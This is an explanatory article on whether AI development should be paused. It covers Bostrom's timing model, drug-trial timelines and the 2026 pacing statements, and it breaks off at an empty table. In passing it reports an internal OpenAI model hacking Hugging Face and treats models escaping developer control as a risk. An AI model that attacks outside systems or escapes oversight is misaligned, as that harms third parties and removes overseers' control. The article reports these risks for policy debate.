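# The argument from incremental AI progress against a pause, and proposals to pause AI in stages

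## The argument for taking the next step, and what a pause would stop

The argument from incremental progress is one of the most common objections to pausing the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Its defenders hold that every advance in AI brings cures, scientific results and better safety tools closer, so the next advance is always worth making. They are responding to campaigners, researchers and some employees of AI companies who want those companies to stop or slow building ever more capable models until they can control them. A pause here means halting the development of models more capable than today's, while existing models may stay in use.

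Much of the dispute is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but it is the subject of both the largest hopes and the worst fears about AI. Developers approach it one model at a time, so the question of why they should stop at this model comes up again with each new one.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

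1. Progress in AI brings large benefits.
2. Each more capable model brings those benefits closer.
3. Delay has victims, because people die or suffer in the meantime whom the benefits would have saved.
4. The risk that the next model adds is small, or its developers can manage it.
5. Therefore developers should build the next model.

People who want to slow AI down often accept the first three premises. One is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts a number on premise 3 in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), writing that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies. That figure covers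 all such deaths, and how many of them would result from delaying one model by a day is unknown.

Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone, who lead the campaign group PauseAI US, challenge a more basic part of the argument. They argue that people who equate progress with speed group AI with the steam engine and the smartphone, and extrapolate only from technologies that turned out well. This objection has force against anyone who bases premise 1 on the general record of technology, but less against Amodei or Bostrom, who argue from what AI in particular could do for medicine.

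The argument depends more on premise 4, which its defenders support in different ways. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that developers learn by releasing less powerful versions first, so they don't have only one chance to get things right. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* quotes the passage with approval. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta relies on the market. *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026) reports his view that people will not want AI agents that disregard their instructions, so every company has a strong motive to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Altman's reason holds only while one model's mistakes are survivable and teach developers something about the next, while Zuckerberg's covers the faults that customers can see.

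Bostrom does not rely on premise 4. He compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation for severe heart disease that will be fatal if untreated. On this analogy, the next step can be worth taking even if the risk is large, as long as it is smaller than what people lose by waiting. Bostrom's timing model, which counts only the interests of people now alive, often favours going ahead even when the chance of catastrophe is high.

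The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. A small risk may still be worth reducing, and if a short wait would reduce it by enough, the right course is to wait and then take the step. Also, once developers have built the next model, the same premises apply to the one after it, so the argument would justify never stopping.

*What each further step of AI progress delivers* covers premises 1 and 2. *What waiting costs and what it buys* covers premise 3 and the gap just described. *How much safety a pause buys while computing power grows* covers whether developers can manage the risk in premise 4. *Whether many justified steps add up to a justified course* covers the move from one step to many.

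### Models, compute and two kinds of risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, released or not. The definition includes unreleased models because companies use their newest models internally before they sell them.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training produces a new model, while inference is running a finished one to serve users, as when someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter. A company can move much of its compute from one use to the other, so a halt to training would not require anyone to switch off a data centre. Zuckerberg reportedly wants compute to go overwhelmingly to serving people and not to a race for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI.

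State risk is danger that builds up with the time spent at a given level of capability. A family living on a flood plain, for example, faces more of it in ten years than in one. Step risk, which Bostrom calls "transition" risk, is danger that comes from moving to a more capable model, however long the move takes. Jumping across a stream carries this kind of risk, since waiting on the bank for an hour beforehand doesn't make the jump more dangerous. Bostrom's heart patient faces both state risk, the daily chance of a fatal attack, and step risk, the chance of dying on the operating table.

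With AI, criminals using today's models for cyberattacks are a state risk, while a new model escaping its developers' control is a step risk. A pause prolongs exposure to the state risk and postpones the step risk, but it makes the step safer only if people use the time to find a safer way to take it.

### What each kind of limit leaves running

Writers on the subject use "pause", "slowdown" and "ban" loosely, and opponents of one measure often argue against another. Four measures need separating.

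| Measure | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on deployment | The release of a model, or certain uses of it | Training of new models, and the developer's own use of unreleased ones |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; it deliberately slows the rate at which frontier models become more capable | Training, research, releases and inference, at a slower rate of advance |
| Pause | Development of models more capable than those that exist | Inference on existing models, and work to make them safer |
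| Permanent ban | The same development, with no provision for resuming it | Existing models, unless the ban also covers the hardware they need |

A limit on deployment would do the least of these to slow progress, since the model that causes harm may never be released. In the summer of 2026 an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The blogger Zvi gives this event much weight in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. A rule against selling that model would not have prevented the attack. Amodei's later proposals for legislation go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as wanting government to be able to block the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their commercial release. Blocking training and internal use would amount to a pause if officials did it to every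 developer at once.

Advocates of a pause have been fairly specific about its scope. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called in November 2026 for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would exempt narrow models, such as voice systems and Google DeepMind's biology model AlphaFold, and would let companies keep selling inference. Their engineers could meanwhile make existing models more reliable, close loopholes that let users get around safeguards, and help patch critical infrastructure. Elmore and De Simone likewise accept that a pause would mean no new frontier models, but expect research to fill the time. So a pause would delay only the benefits that need a more capable general model. Doctors, scientists and programmers would keep whatever they can get out of existing models, which narrows premise 3 considerably.

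Pacing is harder to define, because a slow enough pace is effectively a pause. Amodei says pacing means giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He says it does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he expects progress to "still seem fast". A staged pause applies a pause, a slowdown or both in steps, with rules for when each step begins, tightens or ends.

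Even among supporters of the strictest proposals, few people want a strictly permanent ban. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called for a prohibition that governments could lift after broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a worldwide treaty of unlimited duration, but even they seem to Bostrom to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay. Their ban, like Hendrycks's pause, has no end date, but it is wider than his because it covers the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms.

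### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essay

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter that eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were early signatories. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, liability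 for harm and public money for safety research. It did not ask for a stop to AI development in general, and a week later the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated that it implied no ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

In the debate that followed in 2023, Yudkowsky called for much more than a six-month pause. Writing in *Time* on 29 March, he wanted to "shut it all down", with airstrikes on data centres that broke the moratorium. The magazine *Reason* took the opposite side and argued that developers should carry on by trial and error, because the letter's standard of confidence would require nearly perfect foresight. The economist Robin Hanson asked regulators to wait, arguing that nobody yet knew how future systems would fail.

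The third date is 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a three-paragraph statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It starts from the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research, and sees a real risk that capabilities will then advance faster than people can understand and control them. It says that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and its only request is that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

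A copy of the petition made on the day of publication, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A week later, Congressman Josh Gottheimer put the number above 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI and John Schulman of Thinking Machines. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

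The list is a lopsided sample of opinion. In an early count that Zvi reproduces, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn, signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. The list carries weight because its signatories are senior. Signatories also hold different views on a pause. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed because an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon become urgent, while a colleague known as viemccoy signed but said he was "not in favor of stopping". Soares reviewed the text clause by clause and thought it decent by the standards of 2024 but far too mild about the chance that AI destroys civilisation.

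In his September 2026 essay, Amodei took up the same theme but went further than the July signatories, who wanted the means to slow down. He asked companies to begin slowing the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

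### Five positions

Most parties to the dispute agree that AI could bring great benefits, but they disagree about premise 4 and about how much a delay would help.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants AI development to continue at full speed. At a conference in San Francisco in September 2026, he reportedly argued that innovation and safety are compatible, that AI safety needs no new laws, and that companies should move as fast as they can and pause if they feel they have lost control or their product is unsafe. His position thus allows for a pause, but each company would decide on its own when to begin one and would have to notice the danger in time.

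Bostrom favors moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which is the best course for many settings of his model. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wants to prepare for a slowdown. He signed the July statement without knowing whether or when one will be necessary, and in a comment that Zvi reprints, he calls it negligent to have no plan for carrying one out. Amodei has moved beyond preparation but does not support a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

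Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, answered the next day that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He says the pause would give more time and show China that the United States is serious about an international agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, whereas he reads Amodei as thinking a domestic slowdown may be enough. Lifland's pause is also conditional. If negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to them.

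Yudkowsky and Soares want an indefinite ban, enforced by international treaty. They think that building superintelligence with present knowledge would almost certainly cause human extinction. For someone who believes that, no cure the next model might help find can justify a step towards superintelligence.

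## What each further step of AI progress delivers

People who say that the next model will bring cures closer may mean any of three things. Doctors and scientists could make wider use of existing models, somewhat better models could solve problems that today's cannot, or AI could become superintelligent and do most of the science itself. A pause would delay better general models and superintelligence, but not wider use of existing models.

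Promises about cancer often conflate different kinds of AI. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) distinguishes what several AI leaders have meant by them. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told the story of a man who used ChatGPT to find the people, machines and techniques for a personalised vaccine that extended his sick dog's life. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has in mind tools like AlphaFold, which speeds up the search for drugs by predicting the shapes of proteins. Amodei is relying on recursive self-improvement to eventually produce a model that can solve nearly everything. Only Amodei's approach depends on the models that a pause would stop. The chatbot in Brockman's story would stay in service, and Hendrycks's version of a pause would exempt AlphaFold.

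Dario Amodei makes the strongest claim. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI smarter than Nobel laureates, working in millions of copies, could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent. In September 2026 he said AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* makes the related argument that cures people expect only in the distant future, such as a cure for cancer in 2200, could come much sooner with AI. If that is right, anyone who slows AI down adds to what accelerationists call the invisible graveyard, the people whom faster progress would have saved. Tristan Harris describes this argument in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, noting that cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, and then asks whether the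 technology can do what its makers promise. Huffington (2026), in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, thinks the boldest predictions are overblown and oversimplified.

### Benefits that need no new model

Medicine does not make full use of the treatments and tests it already has. To take an example unrelated to AI, existing antiviral drugs cure about 95 per cent of the hepatitis C patients who take them, yet two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment, according to figures that Demsas cites. Cancer screening is also underused. Nearly all patients whose breast cancer is found before it spreads are alive five years later, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread, but about a quarter of American adults were behind on their recommended screenings in 2021. In the MASAI trial of mammography, AI detection software contributed to a 12 per cent fall in interval cancers,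 which are found between screening appointments. More clinics could install such software, and more patients could be screened, without anyone training a larger model.

A pause might even speed up these benefits. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, proposed in August 2026 that regulators set risk thresholds for automated AI research. If a company crossed one, government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research into serving users, building applications such as AlphaFold, or making AI safer. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (Thayer 2026) rejects pacing in its title but also calls for companies to shift AI from self-improvement to curing cancer, which would move resources in much the same direction. Neither proposal works automatically, because chips that a pause frees from training will go to whatever customers pay for, which may be advertising or office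 software before oncology.

### One drug's route to patients

Better AI can shorten parts of the work of developing new treatments. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is often fatal. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein to attack, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The table shows the drug's progress so far. Its figures come from the company's scientific paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, from the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, and from AllSci's *Insilico's AI-designed TNIK inhibitor rentosertib advances to Phase III IPF trial* (2026). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase III dose on 9 September.

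| Stage | Rentosertib | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | About 18 months, against a usual 4 to 5 years | Computing, chemistry and animal tests |
| Phase I: is it safe in healthy people? | Began in 2021; 78 volunteers in the main trial | Recruiting, dosing and observing people |
| Phase IIa: is it safe in patients, and does it seem to help? | 71 patients for 12 weeks; results published in June 2025 | Recruiting patients and following them |
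| Phase III: does it work? | 320 patients at 47 centres in China, each treated for 52 weeks; first dose in September 2026 | The speed at which the disease progresses |
| Regulator's review | Not yet reached | Officials' examination of the evidence |

AI saved about three years, all of them before the first volunteer took the drug. Human testing has already lasted about five years, and the first Phase III patient will not complete treatment until September 2027. The trial measures how fast patients' lung capacity declines over a year, so each patient must be followed for a year however good the software becomes.

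The early results show why doctors cannot skip it. In Phase IIa, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres among those on placebo. But Griffin (2026), in *The Arising*, a physician's newsletter, notes that seven people stopped the treatment because of liver problems. Three patients on the highest dose went into hospital when their fibrosis suddenly worsened, while the placebo group had one such episode and no hospital stay. With 71 patients in four groups, nobody can tell whether the drug or chance caused these events.

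Another drug, zasocitinib, is nearer to approval. It treats psoriasis, and the review *Advancing therapeutic frontiers* (2026) describes it as AI-designed. The drugmaker Takeda acquired it in 2022. *New and Emerging Oral/Topical Small-Molecule Treatments for Psoriasis* reports good results from a Phase II trial in 259 patients, and Phase III covered nearly 3,000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a direct comparison, 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, against 14 per cent on Sotyktu, an older drug that acts on the same protein. Zasocitinib is therefore a better molecule for a target that another company had already shown to matter. Rentosertib is a harder test of AI, because no approved drug for its disease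 acts on its target, TNIK.

### What better AI has changed in drug trials

Industry-wide figures show little room for savings at the design stage. Clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years, and about 7.9 per cent of the candidates that enter Phase I win approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* (2025). Cancer drugs take longer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) gives an average of 10.8 years for the three phases, and less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all.

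Suppose discovery takes 4.5 years and trials take 8.3, or 12.8 years in total. Cutting discovery to 18 months, as Insilico did, would reduce the total to 9.8 years, nearly a quarter less. A later model that designed a perfect molecule overnight would save at most another year and a half. If the process takes 9.8 years, a drug begun in December 2026 would reach patients in the autumn of 2036, near the end of Amodei's ten years. His forecast therefore depends on much faster trials, or on drugs that are already well into development.

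Better AI could help more by raising the share of drug candidates that succeed. The best-known evidence is an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of 75 AI-discovered compounds that have entered trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* (2025) reports that, in this analysis, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. The Phase I rate of about 87 per cent is well above the historical 40 to 65 per cent, but the Phase II rate of 40 per cent is typical.

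Phase I mostly tests whether the body tolerates the molecule and how long it stays in the blood. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps the patient, which depends on the biology of the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) concludes from the two rates that AI is good at making molecules with suitable drug properties but does not yet reduce the risk that acting on the target won't help.

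But ten trials are too few to show whether AI already helps in Phase II, since four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The Phase I advantage is better supported, but the choice of projects may explain part of it. Critics point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

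If the Phase I advantage is real, raising the success rate from its historical level to 87 per cent would multiply approvals by between 1.3 and 2.2, provided the additional drugs that passed did as well as others in the later phases. This increase has not appeared so far. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, estimate that AI cuts early discovery time by 30 to 70 per cent, but they put the chance of approval at 8 to 12 per cent, the same as for the industry as a whole. Companies also drop drugs for reasons that no model can fix. Sumitomo and the AI company Exscientia found DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, unusually quickly, and it had a good safety profile in Phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that development nevertheless ended after that phase.

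Somewhat better models could still help a good deal with drug design. AlphaFold has trouble with proteins that change shape, with proteins in cell membranes, which about half of today's drugs target, and with predicting how a drug-like molecule affects an enzyme. Khairil and colleagues also report that it often misplaces between 7 and 20 per cent of a protein's side chains, the small groups of atoms to which a drug may have to bind. A successor without these faults would help chemists choose and shape molecules. Developers could build it during a pause that covered only the largest general models, because it would be a specialised biology model, like the software that found rentosertib.

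### Where answers can be checked at once

Mathematics gives the premise its best support. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even a slight improvement on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, which in practice puts it out of reach of efficient algorithms. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Twelve days later OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The Lean version was ready the next day, and OpenAI published the proof and the Lean version on 26 October, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

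One extra day was enough to establish that a 35-year-old conjecture was true, but it will take at least another year to learn whether rentosertib works. This difference affects how models learn as well as how people use them. A model can make millions of attempts and improve from them if each is checked immediately, but results for a proposed cancer drug arrive years later, from a few dozen patients, and often don't show why the model was wrong. IFP says that gains in fields with checkable answers may therefore not carry over to messy real-world tasks. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform the world, was sceptical for this reason when she debated cancer with Demsas, whose own reporting had left her cautiously optimistic.

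### Emma Pierson's preference for delay

*I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, makes a personal version of this argument. Emma Pierson, who wrote it, is a professor of AI with a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. She was 35 and had had her ovaries removed a few weeks earlier. Carriers' risk of breast cancer rises to one in four by age 40. Amodei mentored her when she was a student. Few people have more to gain from the next model if cures are as near as he thinks, but she hopes for delays.

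Pierson gives two reasons. The first is that she does not expect AI to cure cancer soon, or at least would not bet her life on it. AI is strongest where it can generate endless data and experiment freely, as in chess and, to a large extent, mathematics and programming. Data on cancer are finite and come from experiments and trials that cannot run as fast as a computer, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. Most of the experts in a survey she advised on also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. The second reason is that medicine has yet to take full advantage of existing AI, including AlphaFold, chatbots, and algorithms that match or beat radiologists at many kinds of image analysis. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, but now they describe the analysis in plain English and AI does the rest.

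Her other reason is that more powerful AI will have effects far beyond medicine, and institutions are not ready for them. If cures were the only result, she would welcome it. The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo takes a similar view in *Curing cancer won’t redeem AI* (2026). Teslo sets aside whether AI will cure cancer and argues that even a cure would not be worth a permanent loss of agency and purpose for most people.

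One reply to Pierson's medical argument is that she extrapolates from current AI, while Amodei's prediction concerns huge numbers of systems that outthink the best scientists. Such systems might overcome the shortage of data by designing more informative experiments, or by picking targets so well that few trials fail. Past trials cannot refute this, because they tested drugs that people found with much weaker tools. Insilico, for example, designed rentosertib before ChatGPT existed. But this reply abandons the claim that every step brings cures closer at a steady rate. It implies that most of the medical benefit would come with superintelligence, and that earlier steps would get new drugs to patients only modestly sooner.

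Pierson's essay weakens the medical case for speed, but it doesn't settle whether to pause. Amodei expects cures soon and still accepts a slower pace, while a reader who shares Pierson's doubts could oppose a pause because a model that does little for cancer may do a lot for other sciences.

### The same gains help attackers

An attempt to break into a computer, like a proof and unlike a drug trial, can be checked quickly. The attacker learns within seconds whether it worked, so each new model is likely to help with hacking sooner than it helps with disease. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's computer security agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the attackers combined automated tools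 with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. They used existing methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Defenders benefit too. For instance, the makers of the Firefox browser made several security changes after Anthropic's Claude Mythos found weaknesses in it. But defenders have to install a fix on every machine, because attackers can still exploit any machine that lacks it.

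Biology has a similar problem. IFP cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. Attackers using such help would still need a laboratory and would face some of the delays that slow drug developers, but they would not need to run a Phase III trial.

Fear of misuse can also delay the medical benefits of a new model until someone works out how to release it safely. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering most basic questions about biology because it worried about bioweapons. As Pierson points out in an essay in The Atlantic, the more capable model was for a time far less useful for cancer research than the weaker ones before it. A couple of days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it,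 probably because of its potential for cyberattacks, and Anthropic temporarily shut it down.

### What a year's halt would forgo

If every developer stopped in December 2026, at today's level, and resumed a year later, the FDA would still decide on zasocitinib in March, and the lung patients in China would still take rentosertib. Hospitals could keep installing screening software. Researchers would keep their current chatbots, and mathematicians would keep the models that proved the two conjectures. If the halt exempted narrow models, work on better versions of AlphaFold would continue too.

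In the short run, the halt would most affect mathematics, software and other fields with checkable answers. AI can advance a lot in these fields in a year, as October's proofs show, and researchers would go without solutions that the next models could have found and today's cannot. The halt would also delay new hacking abilities, which belong to the same fields, but attackers would keep the models they already use, so the present danger would remain. Safety researchers would also go without better models as tools, a loss assessed in *How much safety a pause buys while computing power grows*.

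In medicine, a year's halt in AI progress would delay some treatments by up to a year, mostly from the mid-2030s onwards. If a treatment needs next year's model to design it and then eight years of testing, starting a year late means finishing a year late. The halt matters less where promising candidates are already waiting for money, patients and trial sites, since a new candidate would only have joined the queue. Most projects in which AI leads the discovery have not yet reached human trials, which suggests that such a queue exists. The halt would therefore delay only the treatments that need a general model better than today's and would not have had to wait anyway. Nobody knows how many treatments that is, but the loss would be much smaller than the full toll of disease, which defenders of the next step tend to quote.

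Superintelligence could change this estimate entirely. If it is close and would cure most diseases within a few years of arriving, a year's halt would delay those cures by about a year, and an enormous number of people would die who could have been saved. The argument that a short halt would do patients great harm has to rest on superintelligence, which is also the step whose safety is most in doubt, because existing models and modest improvements do not support that claim.

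## What waiting costs and what it buys

Delaying superintelligence could lead to many deaths, but the extra time for safety work could also make superintelligence less likely to kill everyone. In the 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom calculates how long a delay would be worthwhile, measured in expected years of life. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist.

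Bostrom prefers his comparison with heart surgery to the more common one with Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses surgery dies of his disease, while someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. When to operate depends on how dangerous the disease is, whether a better surgeon will soon be available, how much the patient's life would improve afterwards and how he feels about risk. Each of these factors has a counterpart in the model.

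### Now or never

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never building it. Bostrom estimates that the average living person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. If that rate held indefinitely, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

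If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. This exceeds the 40 years they could expect without superintelligence as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised the remaining years people could expect only from 40 to 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The striking 97 per cent figure applies to a choice that nobody faces, between going ahead with AI now and never going ahead. A patient told that an operation is 90 per cent likely to kill him will ask whether it would be safer next year before he compares it with no operation at all.

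### How long to wait

Suppose instead that developers could launch superintelligence at any time, and that safety work steadily lowers the risk. The hazard of death is the yearly death rate among people still alive. In Bostrom's timing model, it is m₀ = 1/40 for everyone before the launch, which gives an average of 40 more years of life, and it falls to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀. Safety work shrinks that probability at a continuous rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). If safety work removes 20 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.223.

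The number of years people can expect to live, if the launch comes at time t, is then:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the number of years they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Take a moment when the risk is 50 per cent and safety work is removing a fifth of it each year. Waiting then costs about 17.5 years of life expectancy per year, because 2.5 per cent of people die who would otherwise have had an even chance of 1,400 more years. It gains about 157 years, nearly all of them from the falling risk, so people should wait. When the risk is 5 per cent, waiting costs about 33 years of life expectancy per year and gains only about 17, so they should launch. The cost and the gain are equal when the risk is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀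 + r), which here is about 9.8 per cent. The best delay is simply the time it takes to get there:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk falls by 20 per cent a year, the best delay is about 7.3 years when the starting risk is 50 per cent and 3.2 years when it is 20 per cent. At 5 per cent there is no reason to wait, because the risk is already below 9.8 per cent, the level at which further delay stops being worthwhile. In the 50 per cent case, waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 1,060, but about one person in six dies during the wait, and the launch still has nearly a one in ten chance of killing everyone else.

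The table gives the best delay for other speeds of safety work. The launch levels and the 20 per cent row come from the formula. The other delays are in Bostrom's paper, except that it prints 14.3 years where the formula gives 31.4, an error a reader caught.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once risk is down to | Delay from 5% | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 95% |
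|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | None | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If safety work achieves nothing, waiting only lets people die, and the choice is again between now and never. If it lowers the risk very fast, a short wait is enough. The best delay is longest when safety work lowers the risk at a moderate speed and the starting risk is high. So the best delay depends heavily on that speed, which nobody has measured. *How much safety a pause buys while computing power grows* covers the evidence.

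Because the rule ties the launch to a level of risk and not a date, people who repeated the calculation every year would not keep putting off the launch. A real pause could still fail to end for political reasons, which *Whether a temporary pause would end* covers.

### How many people die during the wait

A hazard of 1/40 is too high for short waits. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of a world population of roughly 8.3 billion. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, more than three times as many, because it applies the same death rate every year, whereas most people now alive are decades from the age at which death becomes likely.

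The launch rule depends only on the hazard at the time of the decision, so the real death rate can be used directly in the formula. With safety improving by 20 per cent a year, the risk at which developers should launch then falls from 9.8 per cent to about 2.9 per cent. The best delay rises from 7.3 years to about 12.7 if the starting risk is 50 per cent, from 3.2 years to 8.6 if it is 20 per cent, and from zero to about 2.4 years if it is 5 per cent. These delays are slightly too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, a more realistic death rate makes a pause of several years much easier to justify without changing Bostrom's ethical assumptions.

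The best date also differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of about 31 per cent, and would wait only about two years if the risk started at 50 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, and so loses almost nothing by waiting another year.

Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. He adds that if a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social welfare do, it should move faster than his averages imply. Some people think that about 70 years is a full life and further years add little, which would favour the young and a longer wait. Bostrom answers that this intuition comes mostly from the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence is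 supposed to cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Impatience, better lives and dislike of risk

So far the model gives a year of life in the 30th century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years count for about 33, while the 40 years people expect without superintelligence count for about 18. This alone cuts the limit in the choice between now and never from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

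Bostrom then adds two more assumptions, that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now and that people dislike risk. Few would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death, even though their average lifespan would be the same as if they refused. He represents this with a standard utility function, in which each extra year adds a little less value than the one before, and uses studies in health economics to set how quickly that value falls. The table shows the best delay when safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

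| Version of the model | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
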